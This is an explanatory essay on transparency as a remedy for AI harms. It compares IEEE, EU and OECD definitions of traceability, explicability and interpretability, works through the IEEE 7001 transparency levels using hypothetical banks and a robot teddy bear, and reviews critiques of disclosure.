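# The limits of transparency as a remedy for AI harms: traceability, explicability and interpretability

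## What transparency is meant to do, and its three parts

In the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means giving honest, relevant information about a system to someone with a stake in it. The information can come from the system itself or from the people who build or run it. The recipient might be a patient, a loan applicant, a safety inspector or a judge. Opacity is the lack of transparency. Full transparency means disclosing everything (code, data, model, records) to everyone, for any purpose.

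Transparency is among the most common remedies that governments, companies and researchers propose for harm from AI. A remedy prevents a harm, corrects it or compensates whoever suffered it. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency was one of five that appeared in more than half.

*Ethically Aligned Design*, a book-length set of recommendations whose first full edition appeared in 2019, sets out the reasoning for transparency. Volunteers wrote it for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that sets technical standards, but they did not speak officially for the association. The reasoning starts from the complexity of systems such as diagnostic tools and driverless cars. Users find it hard to follow how these systems work, and development is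 often so spread out that nobody can easily settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Ethically Aligned Design* argues that harm becomes more likely and greater when users do not understand what they are using, or when nobody repairs a fault after an accident. It also holds that accountability is impossible without transparency. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adds the aim that people harmed by an AI system's output should have enough information to challenge it.

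Part of transparency's appeal is probably political, because a legislature can require a bank to disclose how it lends without first agreeing on what fair lending is. But the IEEE paper warned that transparency may take up a significant portion of a system's development resources.

### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the systems in dispute use machine learning, in which a program fits a rule to examples, called training data, rather than a programmer writing the rule. The result is a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs, called features, into an output such as a probability, a label or a sentence. For a credit model, the features might be income, existing debt and missed payments. The function is written f(x; θ), where x is the list of features for one case and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that the training program adjusts until the outputs fit the examples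 well. A simple credit model can have fewer than ten parameters, while a large language model has billions.

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, either because the owner hides them or because nobody can make sense of them. One common response is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, a second program might slightly raise an applicant's income, rerun a credit model and record how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the program lists income as important. Because the account comes from the second program rather than the model, it can be wrong about the model.

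### The IEEE's wording

The draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* that the IEEE circulated in December 2017 says that transparency also covers "traceability, explicability, and interpretability". The 2019 edition changed "explicability" to "explainability" but kept the same test, under which a system is transparent if it is possible to discover "how and why" it made a particular decision or, if it is a robot, acted as it did. A record of the inputs and the calculation may be enough to establish how a system reached an output, but answering "why" requires a reason that somebody can understand.

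Both versions name five audiences. Users need to know what the system is doing and why. Its creators, including the people who validate and certify it, need to know its processes and input data. Accident investigators need material to work from, lawyers and judges need evidence, and the public needs grounds for confidence in the technology. The IEEE text notes that the level of transparency "will necessarily be different for each stakeholder", and the mechanisms it suggests would give each audience information it can use rather than full transparency. Someone with a care robot at home would get a "why-did-you-do-that button". A certification agency would get the algorithms and an account of how the makers had verified them. Accident investigators would get securely stored records of sensor data and internal states, like those from an aircraft's flight recorder.

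The transparency principle in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is more absolute than the discussion under it. The principle is that "the basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable", where A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems, and the next principle requires "an unambiguous rationale" for decisions. Yet *Ethically Aligned Design* concedes that when a system performs a task non-deterministically, so that the same input can give different results, the task "may defy simple explanation". It does not settle what "always" should mean for such a system. It recommends new standards with measurable levels of transparency, and IEEE 7001 followed.

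Neither the draft nor the 2019 passage defines the three parts. The project's own word list, *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017), compiled for the IEEE's committees, has no definitions of explicability, explainability or interpretability. It includes transparency, with a column for each of five ways of using the word. The computing and engineering columns have no definition, only the note "We welcome recommendations!", although members of those two fields would have to build transparent systems.

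For government and policy, Jordan and colleagues described transparency as a process in which someone requests information and receives it complete, within the limits of public law, undistorted, and in a form suited to their ability to interpret it. For ethics, they quoted Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi, who argued in 2009 that transparency is not an ethical principle in its own right but a "proethical condition" that can support or impair other principles, such as safety or informed consent. Turilli and Floridi thought it impairs them when the information is false, inadequate or excessive.

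Working definitions of the three parts therefore have to come from how people use the words:

- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, on what inputs, and who made the decisions behind it.
- Explicability, or explainability in later IEEE texts, is the ability to give reasons for a system's behaviour that a particular audience can follow.
- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs.

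Traceability depends on records. Explicability depends on the audience, because a reason that satisfies a statistician may mean nothing to a borrower. Interpretability comes in degrees and concerns the model as a whole more than any one decision.

### One refused loan at three banks

A hypothetical case shows how much traceability, explicability and interpretability can differ. Suppose three banks, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each refuse a person's application for an £8,000 loan.

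Alder Bank uses a model with several million parameters to assess loan applications. When it refuses one applicant, it stores the application, the version of the model, the output (an 11% chance that the applicant will fail to repay), the cut-off (8%), the date, and the name of the manager who approved the cut-off. The decision is traceable, because an inspector can load the same version two years later, enter the same application and get 11% again. But nobody at Alder can explain why the model gave 11% rather than a figure below the cut-off, and the applicant received a one-line refusal.

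Birch Bank uses the same kind of model but logs nothing. It runs a post hoc method on each refusal, and its letter tells the applicant that their debts are high for their income. Anyone can follow that reason, so Birch has explicability, but the model itself is still unreadable. If the applicant disputes the debt figure a year later, nobody can establish what figure the model received or which version was running. The definition of explicability also doesn't guarantee that the reason in the letter is what drove the output.

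Cedar Bank uses a scorecard to decide whether to lend. Every applicant starts with 50 points, gains 1 for each £1,000 of yearly income, loses 2 for each £1,000 of debt and loses 15 for each missed payment in the past three years. Cedar lends at 60 points or more. An analyst can calculate a score by hand and see that one missed payment lowers it as much as £7,500 of debt, which is about as interpretable as a model gets. But the scorecard never leaves the analysts' office, and when an applicant is refused, the clerks who type in the figures keep only the word "refused". Nobody can then reconstruct the decision or give the applicant the reasons for it, because the figures are gone.

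Cedar's case is a little contrived, because a bank with such a simple scorecard would only need to save the inputs to give reasons for every refusal. In principle, a system can have some of the three parts without the others, and Alder and Birch show that this happens easily once the model is large. But each part makes the others easier to achieve.

### The same words in other hands

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019, also divided transparency into three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology, gives the details. Traceability covers how people gathered and labelled the data, as well as the algorithms and the decisions. One purpose is to find out why a decision was wrong so that the mistake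 does not recur. Explainability includes an organisation's ability to explain why it deployed the system and how far the system shapes the organisation's decisions. Interpretability is not a separate part, because the requirement that people be able to understand the system's decisions falls under explainability, along with a warning that a more explainable system may be less accurate.

Communication is the part with no counterpart among the IEEE's three. According to PANELFIT, people have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and those who use or work with it should be told its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy. Alder, Birch and Cedar all fail on communication, because none of them told the applicant that a model or scorecard contributed to the refusal, or how often that model or scorecard is wrong.

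"Explicability" varies in meaning more than the other terms. The 2018 *AI4People* framework, by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, took four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability as a fifth. It used the term to cover both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Birch Bank's letter would meet the working definition above but not this one, since the applicant has a reason but nobody to hold accountable for it. Socitm, a British association for people who run public-sector technology, uses explicability rather than the IEEE's "transparency" as the overarching term, and places traceability, explainability and interpretability under it.

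The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides transparency differently, into two parts. The first is interpretability, the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context. The second is whether people can justify the system's design, use and outcome, with everything open to inspection. Cedar's scorecard shows why the second part needs separate mention. If the bank added a line that deducted 20 points for living in a certain district, the scorecard would be just as easy to read but much harder to justify.

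The OECD acknowledges that the term "carries multiple meanings". Its principle generally does not extend to source code or proprietary datasets, because these may be trade secrets and may be too technically complex to help anyone understand an outcome. The OECD asks for something closer to Birch's letter, such as the main factors in a decision or the reason two similar-looking cases came out differently. It also warns that a model limited to as many variables as a person can take in may perform worse, and that providing explanations may burden small firms disproportionately.

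A minister who promises "explicable AI" could mean a letter giving reasons, a named official who answers for the system, or a complete archive. These differ in cost and in what they protect against.

### Where opacity comes from

What disclosure can achieve depends on why a system is opaque. In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A 2016 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions labels them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic, and adds that people in the debate had often conflated them.

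Intentional opacity occurs when a company or public agency conceals how its system works, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, which means changing what it measures without changing what it is supposed to measure. Illiterate opacity occurs because most of the people a system affects lack the training to read its code, even when the code is open to all. Intrinsic opacity comes from the scale and complexity of the model. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that scores an email by the words in it. An engineer can print out the weight of every word, but the weights look nothing like the reasons a person would give for calling a message spam.

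Secrecy, lack of training and scale call for different remedies. A court order or a disclosure law can end secrecy. Teaching can reduce the lack of training, and so can an intermediary, such as an auditor or a journalist who reads the code on the public's behalf. None of these does much about scale, because even the engineers who trained the model struggle to understand it. The options for dealing with scale are a simpler model or a post hoc explanation, which may itself be wrong. If Alder Bank published its code and parameters, it would end the secrecy but leave the applicant with several million numbers to interpret. Full transparency alone addresses only secrecy, and several critics have used this to build a broader case against disclosure.

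The IEEE paper describes much the same obstacles for the people who operate AI systems. It says that machine learning might not leave a clear record of the steps that led a system to its current state. Even where records exist, operators may lack access to them or the expertise to decipher them.

### From disclosure to remedy

Suppose Cedar Bank starts logging every input, publishing its scorecard and sending each applicant the full calculation. One applicant's letter shows an income of £30,000, debts of £6,000 and one missed payment, so the score is 50 + 30 − 12 − 15 = 53, seven points short. All three parts of transparency are now in place. But the refusal is a mistake, because the applicant has never missed a payment. A credit agency confused the applicant with someone who has the same name.

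Between this letter and a remedy lie five steps, and each can fail.

1. Someone has to receive the information. The letter may go to an old address, or the bank may put the scorecard on a web page that no borrower ever visits.
2. The recipient has to understand it. A reader who takes "missed payment" to mean a late electricity bill will look for the error in the wrong place.
3. The recipient has to judge the decision. That is easy here, since people know whether they have paid their debts. It would be much harder if the fault lay in the scorecard itself. One letter cannot reveal that a rule falls hardest on a particular district, because that takes the results of many applicants side by side.
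4. Somebody has to have the power to act. The clerk at Cedar may have no authority to override a score, and the credit agency may be slow to answer or under no obligation to the applicant.
5. The action has to stop the harm or repair it. With the error gone the score is 68 and Cedar lends. If the loan was for a van that the applicant needed for a job starting that month, the job may have gone to someone else.

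Losses compound along such a chain. If four out of five people got through each of five steps, only about one in three would reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95% per step, more than one in five would still drop out. These figures are invented, but they show why a study with good results at one step, such as people understanding an explanation, cannot establish that anyone obtained a remedy.

Different people can take these steps. An applicant who throws the letter away can still benefit if a regulator reads Cedar's records, finds the agency's mix-up in hundreds of files and orders a correction. Disclosure can also lead a bank that expects inspectors to drop a bad rule before anybody complains, but only if the inspectors can read the records and the penalty is large enough for the bank to care about.

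## How the IEEE standard measures transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, the Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems, followed *Ethically Aligned Design*. The IEEE began the project in December 2016 and published the standard on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, chaired the working group. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a late draft and its reasoning. The parts about users changed little after that. For *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) used the August 2021 draft and found no significant differences in the published text that affected their study.

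The standard applies to any system that makes its own decisions in response to data, from driverless cars to chatbots and loan software. Its scope, as stated in the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), covers machine learning and training data, and psychological, economic and reputational harm as well as physical harm. According to the same statement, the standard sets requirements for designers to meet but doesn't advise them on how to make a system transparent.

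### The definition

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, the information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". A later draft replaces "honest" with "truthful". Because the information can come from designers, a manual or a record of development decisions counts as much as anything the system displays.

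The standard also addresses traceability, with the condition that a stakeholder should be able to request an explanation of the system's state at one moment, over a past period, or in terms of its general principles.

IEEE 7001 defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. This makes it a subset of transparency, and narrower than explicability in the working definition above, which allows for any audience. Alder Bank's stored file on a refused loan would increase transparency for an inspector but would not increase explainability. Winfield and colleagues offer these definitions as workable rather than universal, and caution that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

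### Five audiences, each with its own scale

A system gets a separate score from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The working group chose five levels above zero as a compromise between fine gradations and steps that people could tell apart. Level 1 describes what a well-designed product of 2021 would already have or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some relied on techniques that were still being researched.

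The levels for users and accident investigators, in shortened form and for robots only, are as follows.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
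| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an open or industry-standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Undefined in the 2021 paper; in the later text, a continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools that help investigators view the log |

Suppose a care robot reverses into a patient. The level 1 recording shows the patient walking up behind it. The level 2 log shows that the rear sensor detected something 40 centimetres away and that the wheels kept turning. At level 3, investigators learn that the robot had decided to return to its charger. At level 4, they learn that it did so because its battery was low, and that it had classed the patient as furniture. Each level narrows the list of possible faults, but only level 4 identifies the misclassification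 that has to be fixed.

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the requirements of every lower level, but the users' levels are not. A maker could provide a "why" function without a manual, and the robot would still reach level 3 for users.

For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, an idea from a proposal called the Turing Red Flag law. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects on bystanders. Certifiers start with documents showing how the maker checked that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. At higher levels they get a simulation of the system, and later they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the maker's tests, including the origin of any training data. Lawyers and expert witnesses start with proof of certified quality management,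 followed by an ethical risk assessment (a structured search for ways the product might harm people), evidence of ethical governance within the company, and then complete audit trails for all of these.

### RoboTED, the robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate an assessment on RoboTED, a fictional toy that connects to the internet, chats with a child through a cloud-based chatbot, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes and moves on motorised limbs. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cared for them, that parents and children might trust it too much, and that hackers might break into it. The toy also kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate, so the transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added one.

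| Audience | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents on the risks, on hacking and on deleting personal data; an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A certificate under a safety standard for electric toys; descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A time-stamped data log |
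| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can obtain |

A parent who reads the whole assessment learns that the manual warns about addiction and over-trust, and that if the bear hurts someone, there will be a record of what its sensors detected and how it moved. Someone choosing between two toys might reasonably prefer the one that keeps such a record.

But the parent can't learn from the scores whether the warnings work. The hazard was that a child would believe RoboTED cares for them. RoboTED announces that it is a robot, but a four-year-old can easily believe both that it is a robot and that it cares. If the bear says something upsetting at bedtime, the parent has no "why" function to use, and can't find the reason in the log either, because at level 2 it holds inputs and outputs but no decisions. RoboTED also scores only 1 for the general public, below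 the levels that deal with data about bystanders, so the parents of a visiting friend might never find out that the bear's eyes are cameras.

The scores also do not measure safety. The lawyers' level 2 depends on whether a document lists the toy's hazards, and a more dangerous toy with an equally thorough document would get the same score. That document could still help a parent after an injury, since it would show what the company knew.

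The paper's other invented product is a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. Its designers choose the transparency levels before building it, and they require a log of its high-level decisions (level 3 for investigators) and full audit trails (level 4 for lawyers). They also record why they omit some higher levels, for example because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. The talking bear would not log its decisions, which the standard permits because it does not require riskier products to reach higher levels. Winfield and colleagues expect makers to choose suitable levels with the help of an ethical risk assessment.

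### Presence and understanding

Every level is a requirement that a system either meets or fails, and the assessor determines whether the property is "demonstrably present". This is easier to satisfy than the definition, which requires information to be meaningful to the person who gets it. The assessor checks for a manual, a function or a log, but nobody has to test what users learn from the manual or whether they could do anything about a bad decision.

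There are sensible reasons for this choice. A manufacturer controls whether a product has a manual but not who reads it. Two assessors will usually agree on whether a robot contains a data recorder, and they can check before anyone buys the robot. Understanding varies from reader to reader, so a test of it would need volunteers, a way to choose them and a pass mark. Winfield and colleagues also point out that the presentation of the documentation greatly affects how well a user can understand the system, so presentation is a fair but indirect measure of understanding.

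Birch Bank, which sends each refused applicant a plain-language reason, would probably reach level 3 for users because the letter explains the system's most recent decision. It would get the same score if most applicants misread the letter or if the bank threw away every reply. If the reason was wrong, Birch would not meet the definition, which requires honesty, but the paper describes no procedure for comparing an explanation with the process that produced the decision. The lack of a procedure matters more now than in 2021, when a "why" function for robots was beyond the state of the art. A language model can now fluently answer almost any "why" question, so the function is much easier to supply, whether or not its answers are true.

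The rule for compliance is weaker still. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a surgical robot with a user manual and no data recorder would qualify. Winfield and colleagues wrote that a bare statement of compliance "would be misleading" and that the result should be reported as the full assessment, audience by audience, with the evidence. This protects a hospital that knows to request the full assessment, but it does less for a shopper who reads "complies with IEEE 7001" on a box, since the label would be true even if the product reached only level 1 for one audience.

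It can be hard to judge even whether the required information is present. Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design, build or manage algorithmic systems, then interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of the standard's first three user levels in a scenario from its appendices, either content moderation on a video site or credit scoring at a lender. Four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and about a third rejected it. One software engineer with 30 years' experience could not decide whether a system met level 1, which calls for "accessible information", because the text gave no detail about who the users were or what they needed to know. A product manager in finance thought a refused borrower mainly needs to know what to do next, and called information without any possibility of action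 "just a justification from the provider".

The survey also raised doubts about whether each level is typically harder than the last, as it is supposed to be. Half of the 32 people who answered rated interactive training material (level 2) as difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for an explanation of the latest activity (level 3).

The sample was small, mostly from France and other European countries and partly from the lead author's own network. The participants were designers rather than users. But the engineer's objection does not depend on how many people share it, because a present-or-absent test only works if assessors agree on what counts as present. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly criticised the words "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" in an October 2021 draft. They also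 thought it unclear how anyone would systematically assess the highest levels, such as those that call for natural-language explanations.

### Difficulties the drafters admit

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the working group left some questions unresolved. One is whether a system counts as transparent when people can examine every part of it but still not understand how the parts behave together, which may be the case for a deep neural network. Such a network does not seem to meet the standard's definition of transparency, because millions of parameters mean nothing to most people. It could still reach the higher levels of the scale for certifiers, because those levels call for source code, training data and test materials, which a maker could provide even if nobody understood the network.

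The group also debated whether a plain log is enough or whether the information needs context, as in an explanation. An explanation is the system's own interpretation of events, and it can introduce bias or error. A log avoids that problem, but readers must interpret it themselves, which an accident investigator can do and most users can't. The group sometimes struggled to foresee what an audience would want the information for. Winfield and colleagues found that without a purpose, it was difficult to decide what to require or how to measure compliance.

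Over-confidence is a more awkward problem for a scale that treats more transparency as better. The paper cites research in which explanation tools made people too confident in a model, and warns that this may add to automation bias, the tendency to place unwarranted trust in automated systems. If a "why" function has that effect, a product could become more dangerous to its users as it moves from level 2 to level 3, and the scoring would not reflect the added danger.

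Transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it, and secrecy is often the first defence against attackers. Winfield and colleagues would settle such conflicts through risk assessment and established security practice, so the standard does not support full transparency, with a score of 5 for every audience, as a general aim.

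They still think scoring is worthwhile for systems that learn, "even–and especially–if assessment exposes transparency gaps". This is probably the best argument for IEEE 7001. A buyer who sees a 0 for accident investigators knows that there will be no record when something goes wrong, but a high score for users is much harder to interpret.

### Use since 2022

Winfield and colleagues suggested judging the standard's success by whether people use it on real systems and develop narrower standards for fields such as driving and healthcare. By late 2026 there was little public record of anyone applying IEEE 7001 to a product on sale. The IEEE lists the standard as active but lists no current projects from the working group that wrote it. Other groups could still build on it.

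The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the standard, and a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, includes it among the technical standards to consider under Britain's AI principles. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes using it to assess existing systems and specify new ones. None of these sources is evidence that a company has changed a product because of the standard.

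European officials examined the draft as a possible source for the technical standards behind the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how well it covered the Act's requirements, with 1 meaning full coverage in ideal detail. It scored 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency towards users. The reviewers also found little in it on how a person could control the system or intervene in its operation. The low transparency score partly reflects a difference in subject, since the proposed Act called for instructions for use with specific contents, while IEEE 7001 mostly concerns explanations of behaviour. The scores are expert judgements of fit with one law, but they are consistent with the standard's own levels, which are most concrete about logs.

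The IEEE has had more visible uptake with CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Its transparency criteria are separate from IEEE 7001, and the IEEE states that the document containing them is not an IEEE standard. Assessors look at six factors that promote transparency, such as a clear description of how the system operates, and three that work against it, including the protection of trade secrets. They score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass. Riskier products must meet more of the criteria.

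CertifAIEd comes closer to providing a remedy than the user levels in IEEE 7001. It requires that users be able to opt out of the system and to challenge its decisions "effectively and efficiently". As evidence, however, a company need only show that a mechanism for challenges exists, not how many challenges succeeded. Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed a 2019 version of the criteria and found so little guidance on scoring that results could depend largely on the assessor. They noted that the IEEE had since produced material that might help.

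In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association reported that 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as CertifAIEd assessors. The IEEE says Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, and its *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* names ThinQ ON, LG Electronics' smart-home hub, as the first AI product to receive it. The mark shows that a product passed, but a buyer would need the underlying scores and evidence to know how transparent the product is and to whom. The IEEE Standards Association has also announced a joint specification for a trust label that would grade AI systems on six principles, including transparency, instead of passing or failing them.

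## Arguments that disclosure does not bring understanding or control

An assessor under IEEE 7001 checks whether a manual, a log or a "why" function exists. The check is useful only if disclosure helps people understand or control the system. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny, who studies communication, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, set out the usual account of how disclosure does this. People observe a system, observation gives them insight, and insight gives them the knowledge they need to govern it. Ananny, Crawford and later critics argue that people can fail to gain this insight, knowledge or control even when the disclosure is honest and complete.

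### Ten limits

Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. In brief:

1. Disclosure can be disconnected from power, so that nothing changes after it.
2. It can do harm, for example by exposing vulnerable people to intimidation.
3. It can hide things. An organisation that has to share its records can print all of them and leave the reader to search hundreds of reams of paper.
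4. It can suggest that the only choices are total secrecy and total openness. Edward Snowden avoided both by letting journalists decide which surveillance documents to publish.
5. It leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters.
6. It does not necessarily build trust, and there is little good evidence that it does.
7. Professionals guard their expertise, and some put on a show of openness that protects it.
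8. It can favour seeing a system over understanding it.
9. Some systems are too complex for even their builders to explain.
10. Systems change, so a disclosure may describe a version that is no longer running.

The points about harm, buried records and false choices mostly concern how to disclose, so a regulator could accept all of them and still require disclosure to the right people. Formal models have since made the point about harm more precise. Three other arguments are more fundamental because they would apply even to well-designed disclosure.

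### Openness without the power to act

Information about a harmful practice stops it only if someone can use that information to shame, punish or abandon whoever is responsible. Some organisations can withstand all three, so disclosure does not stop them, and the public may only become more cynical if it sees a corrupt practice continue. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness.

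The example does not support the argument well. According to the same account, the brokers are strong partly because information that enters the trade often cannot be traced to its source. That is a failure of traceability, so the case shows how well a secretive industry can protect itself rather than how little openness achieves.

The argument also treats power as fixed before the disclosure, although information can help people gain it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes a case from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The site gave workers no way to share what they knew about clients. A separate tool, Turkopticon, made the clients' behaviour visible, and the workers then acted together to get better jobs. But these workers could turn down work from a bad client. The applicant whom Alder Bank refused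 has no such leverage, because the bank loses nothing if people it has already turned away boycott it.

Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful if someone can technically produce it, if it connects to the lives of the people affected, and if it supports the possibility of action. A city could apply this test before publishing anything. A web page listing the parameters of a parking-fine system would fail, while a letter with the photograph of the car and a way to contest the fine would probably pass. The test does not specify how likely an action must be to succeed to count as a "possibility", and the IEEE's CertifAIEd criteria were also weak on this point.

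### Seeing is not knowing

Google's photo app once labelled Black people as gorillas. According to Ananny and Crawford, the engineers behind such systems had total access to the design and code but could not say precisely where the fault lay. If complete access was not enough for the builders to understand their own system, it may not be enough for a regulator.

This is a counterexample to the claim that access is sufficient, but it does not show that access is useless. It also leaves open another way to learn of the failure, which was obvious to anyone who looked at the labels.

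Ananny and Crawford suggest such an approach themselves. They draw on theories of how children learn, from kindergarten building blocks to the programming language LOGO, to argue that people understand complex systems by experimenting with them. For Alder, this would mean letting an inspector submit invented loan applications and watch how the output changes, which would probably teach the inspector more than reading several million parameters. But an inspector can try only a tiny share of the possible applications, and an untried one may turn out differently.

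### People and machines together

The remaining argument is that nobody can work out from the code alone why a system produced a particular result, because an algorithmic decision depends on more than the algorithm. Staff choose the data, clerks type in the figures, managers set the cut-off, and other companies supply the records.

Cedar Bank's mistaken refusal supports this, because the error came from a credit agency and even someone who understood the scorecard perfectly would not have discovered it.

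Ananny and Crawford go further and conclude that transparency cannot explain such a system at all, and that people should look across it rather than inside it. This does not follow, because traceability already covers the people and data behind a decision. A file that named the credit agency would have led an investigator straight to the mistake. Their argument is a good one against publishing only the code, but it is also a reason to record more about the people and organisations around a model, which is a form of transparency.

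### A sealed rule instead of published code

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair.

One argument that disclosure is not enough is that code is hard to read. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could inspect. This argument is weaker now that automated tools find such errors far more readily, but three others still hold. In machine learning, the code contains the training method but not the rule that the training produced. Some systems update their rule after every decision, so any published version is immediately out of date. And a person who reads a published rule still cannot tell whether the organisation applied it in their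 case or an official singled them out on a whim.

They argue that disclosure is unnecessary because a rule can be checked while it stays secret. Their method relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. Like a sealed envelope, it reveals nothing about the file inside, and it will match no other file. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For example, a saleswoman could prove that she had paid enough tax without disclosing her prices. The prover typically has to answer unpredictable challenges, which an honest prover can always meet and a dishonest one would almost certainly fail.

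Kroll and colleagues apply both to the American diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Some applicants suspected the government of favouritism, and winners risked reprisals at home as supposed American collaborators. In 2012, the government at first announced wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. Full disclosure would not have resolved these concerns, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. It would also have revealed who had applied, which applicants wanted to keep private. The redesigned lottery would work as follows.

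1. Long before the draw, the State Department seals its software in a commitment and publishes the commitment in the government's official journal. From then on it cannot change the rule without detection.
2. When the applications are in, it publishes commitments to them as well. The names stay secret, but nobody can alter an application.
3. The department and outsiders together produce a random starting number, for instance by combining a public draw of balls with a number that the department sealed earlier. All the later "random" choices follow from this number, so the draw is repeatable and no single party controls it.
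4. The department runs the lottery and publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed software, applied to the sealed applications, gives exactly those results.
5. If someone disputes the outcome, a court or auditor can order the department to open the envelopes, check that the contents match the commitments, and read the code to see whether it follows the statute.

The public would gain what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, the assurance that the same rule, fixed in advance, decided every case. In the IEEE standard's terms, the scheme provides strong traceability with almost no disclosure, but no explicability or interpretability. If Alder adopted it, the applicant would know that the bank had used the same model for everyone, but would still not know why the model gave 11%.

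The proof also does not establish that the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, or that the inputs are true. Applied to Cedar, it would certify that the bank had used its scorecard correctly, even though the missed payment it scored never happened. In the lottery, it is technically difficult to show that officials have not added invented applicants to the pool. Designers also have to build the scheme in from the start, because it cannot fix a system already built without it.

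A proof can cover some substantive properties, such as whether a credit score would be the same if the applicant's recorded sex were different. But somebody has to define the property first, and Kim (2017), replying to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in code. If an employer trains a model on years of prejudiced hiring decisions, the model can give the same result when an applicant's recorded sex is changed and still score applicants higher for sharing the hobbies and career paths of the men the employer used to hire.

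The scheme works as a threat because a court can open the envelopes. Kroll and colleagues therefore show that public disclosure is often unnecessary, but their scheme still relies on disclosure to a court.

### Rules that are readable but strange

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that disclosing a rule may not be enough, even when the rule is short, because people confuse two different complaints about machine learning.

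A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to work through. To understand a model, a person must at least be able to predict its output from given inputs. This is easiest when there are few inputs and the output moves steadily and in one direction as an input rises, without sudden jumps. An American credit-scoring system from around 1980 failed on several of these counts. It gave applicants 39 points for less than six months at their address, 30 for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for the next two years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years.

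A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rule but cannot see why the rule should hold. The credit system's points for length of residence are an example once someone has written them out. Anyone can look up the score for two years at an address, but it is hard to see why a person who moved in last month should be a better risk.

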